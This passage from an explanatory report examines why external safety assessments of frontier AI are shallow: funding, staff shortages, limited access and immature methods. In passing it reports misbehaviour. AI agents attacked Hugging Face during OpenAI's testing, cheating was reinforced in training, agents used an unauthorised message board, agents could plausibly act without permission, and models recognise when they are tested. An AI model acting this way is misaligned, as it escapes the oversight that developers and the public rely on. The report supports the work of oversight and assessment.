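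Assessors are short of people partly because they are short of money. In an earlier, undated fundraising appeal, METR wrote that its recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", because AI companies' pay was rising quickly. METR can match those companies' base salaries but cannot offer shares. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in shares in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. If METR's 35 employees each cost $500,000 a year and received another $1.5 million in cash to match those shares, one year would cost $70 million, almost all of the commitments METR announced in August.

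Few assessors would need to match developers' pay, since some specialists accept less to work independently. But higher pay mostly moves specialists from one employer to another. If METR hires a safety researcher from OpenAI, outside assessment improves, but OpenAI's own testing may get worse. Increasing the number of specialists requires training new ones, and Irwin reports that this may take longer than many people realise.

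Recruiting has also slowed, according to a technology executive who told TechTarget that AI roles that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or more. The executive named AI safety researchers among the most sought-after specialists. An assessor that wins a four-month contract may therefore be unable to hire anyone for the work before the contract ends.

### How assessments become shallower

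According to the Business Insider report, developers might have to slow their releases if nobody could test new models in time. In the United States, however, developers can still release a model that no outsider has tested, so a shortage of assessors is more likely to make assessments shorter and narrower than to delay releases.

Some assessors told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. The earlier example of 200 tasks run ten times each, at 5 million tokens a run, needs 10 billion tokens. If the limit were 20 million tokens an hour, the full test would take 500 hours, or about three weeks. In one week, the assessor could run each task only three times.

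Fewer runs make it easier to miss something. If a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of its attempts, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once in *k* independent attempts is

*1 − 0.9ᵏ*.

If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, an assessor who gives it ten attempts has a 65% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With only three attempts, the chance falls to 27%, and the report might wrongly describe the model as unable to do the task.

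Assessors have also usually tested only the final version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before its release. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is one of the few organisations able to do the deeper work it recommends, but the attack did happen during the developer's own testing.

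Even the investigation of that attack had a narrow scope. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose during training and how OpenAI could correct it. MINT Research reports that the investigators spent their six days on site reconstructing what the agents did from roughly 1,300 transcripts. In its own report, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced it. The outside investigators could establish much of what happened in July, but they had to rely on OpenAI to explain how the behaviour arose, which matters most for preventing another attack.

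The team was also small for the amount of evidence. According to CNBC, it consisted of two METR employees and a contractor, so its six days at OpenAI gave it at most 18 person-days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their unauthorised message board. To read them all on site, each person would have had to read almost 3,900 a day, so the investigators had to rely on samples or software for much of the material.

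Repeating someone else's assessment is often the easiest work to leave out. A second team the size of Apollo's would cost about another $1 million in staff and might find nothing new. In the double-blind project, Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context, so it tested the method in a second setting but did not check AVERI's result. An assessor with 20 possible new tests and enough staff for five has little reason to repeat a colleague's test instead, even though a wrong result can go unnoticed for years if nobody repeats the work.

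Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assessment depth, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at how the company manages risk. At AAL-4, the highest, the assessor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

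A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the best practice at the time and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR's work inside Anthropic since October has some features of AAL-2, such as access to staff and internal systems. Moving up a level takes more people as well as more access, because interviewing employees and checking a company's security, decisions and internal use of AI is much more work than testing one model.

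### Whether money is the main constraint

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because developers cooperate voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. On this view, developers limit how deep assessments can go, and an assessor with more money would face the same limits.

Several of the examples above support him. Doubling the staff would not help an assessor that has one week and a capped connection. More money would not have brought training into the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) also argued for letting assessors testing for deception see a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

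METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published the same month, is perhaps the best evidence for Chan's view, because METR reached an informative conclusion with only a few dozen staff. It examined four developers, with access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the developers used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not keep a large operation hidden from an active investigation. METR says the depth of its access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier assessments needed.

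However, assessors with good access can quickly run short of staff. When METR's team started work at Anthropic, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that the team would spend most of its time keeping up. Krell based this on security audits he had seen elsewhere, not on knowledge of how METR's team works. But if he is right, giving the same six people access to more systems would add little.

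The science of testing is also immature, and neither money nor access can fix that quickly. Brundage and colleagues judged that audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so a developer could not buy one at any price. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour or to tests that try to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave otherwise. OpenAI has acknowledged that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that testing before release needs to be combined with close monitoring afterwards.

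Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that the assessors' expertise and the ability to repeat their tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An expert with full access may still produce a finding that nobody else can reproduce.

Which constraint matters most depends on the assessment. For a test just before release, the developer's deadline and usage limits probably matter more than the assessor's budget. Once a developer has opened its systems to an embedded team, the limit is likely to be the number of qualified people. For the two highest levels of assurance, nobody has yet worked out how to do the assessment. Money is the immediate obstacle mainly for tests with high upfront costs, such as those that use EquiStamp's unpublished software flaws or long tasks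 that people must complete for comparison.

But in the longer term, money affects all the other constraints. Brundage and colleagues want donors, governments and developers to fund research into making AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible and affordable, and then to try them at the leading companies. Several years of secure funding would let assessors train people instead of competing for existing experts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if developers largely ignore the findings.

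Providing access also takes the developer's money and staff time. In AVERI's pilot, Google had to supply lawyers, engineers and a secure computing system for a test that produced no public score. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but its engineers are usually busy before a launch, when assessors most want their help. Paying the assessor more would not free those engineers. A legal duty to provide access might, because the developer would then have to plan for the work as it does for the rest of the release.
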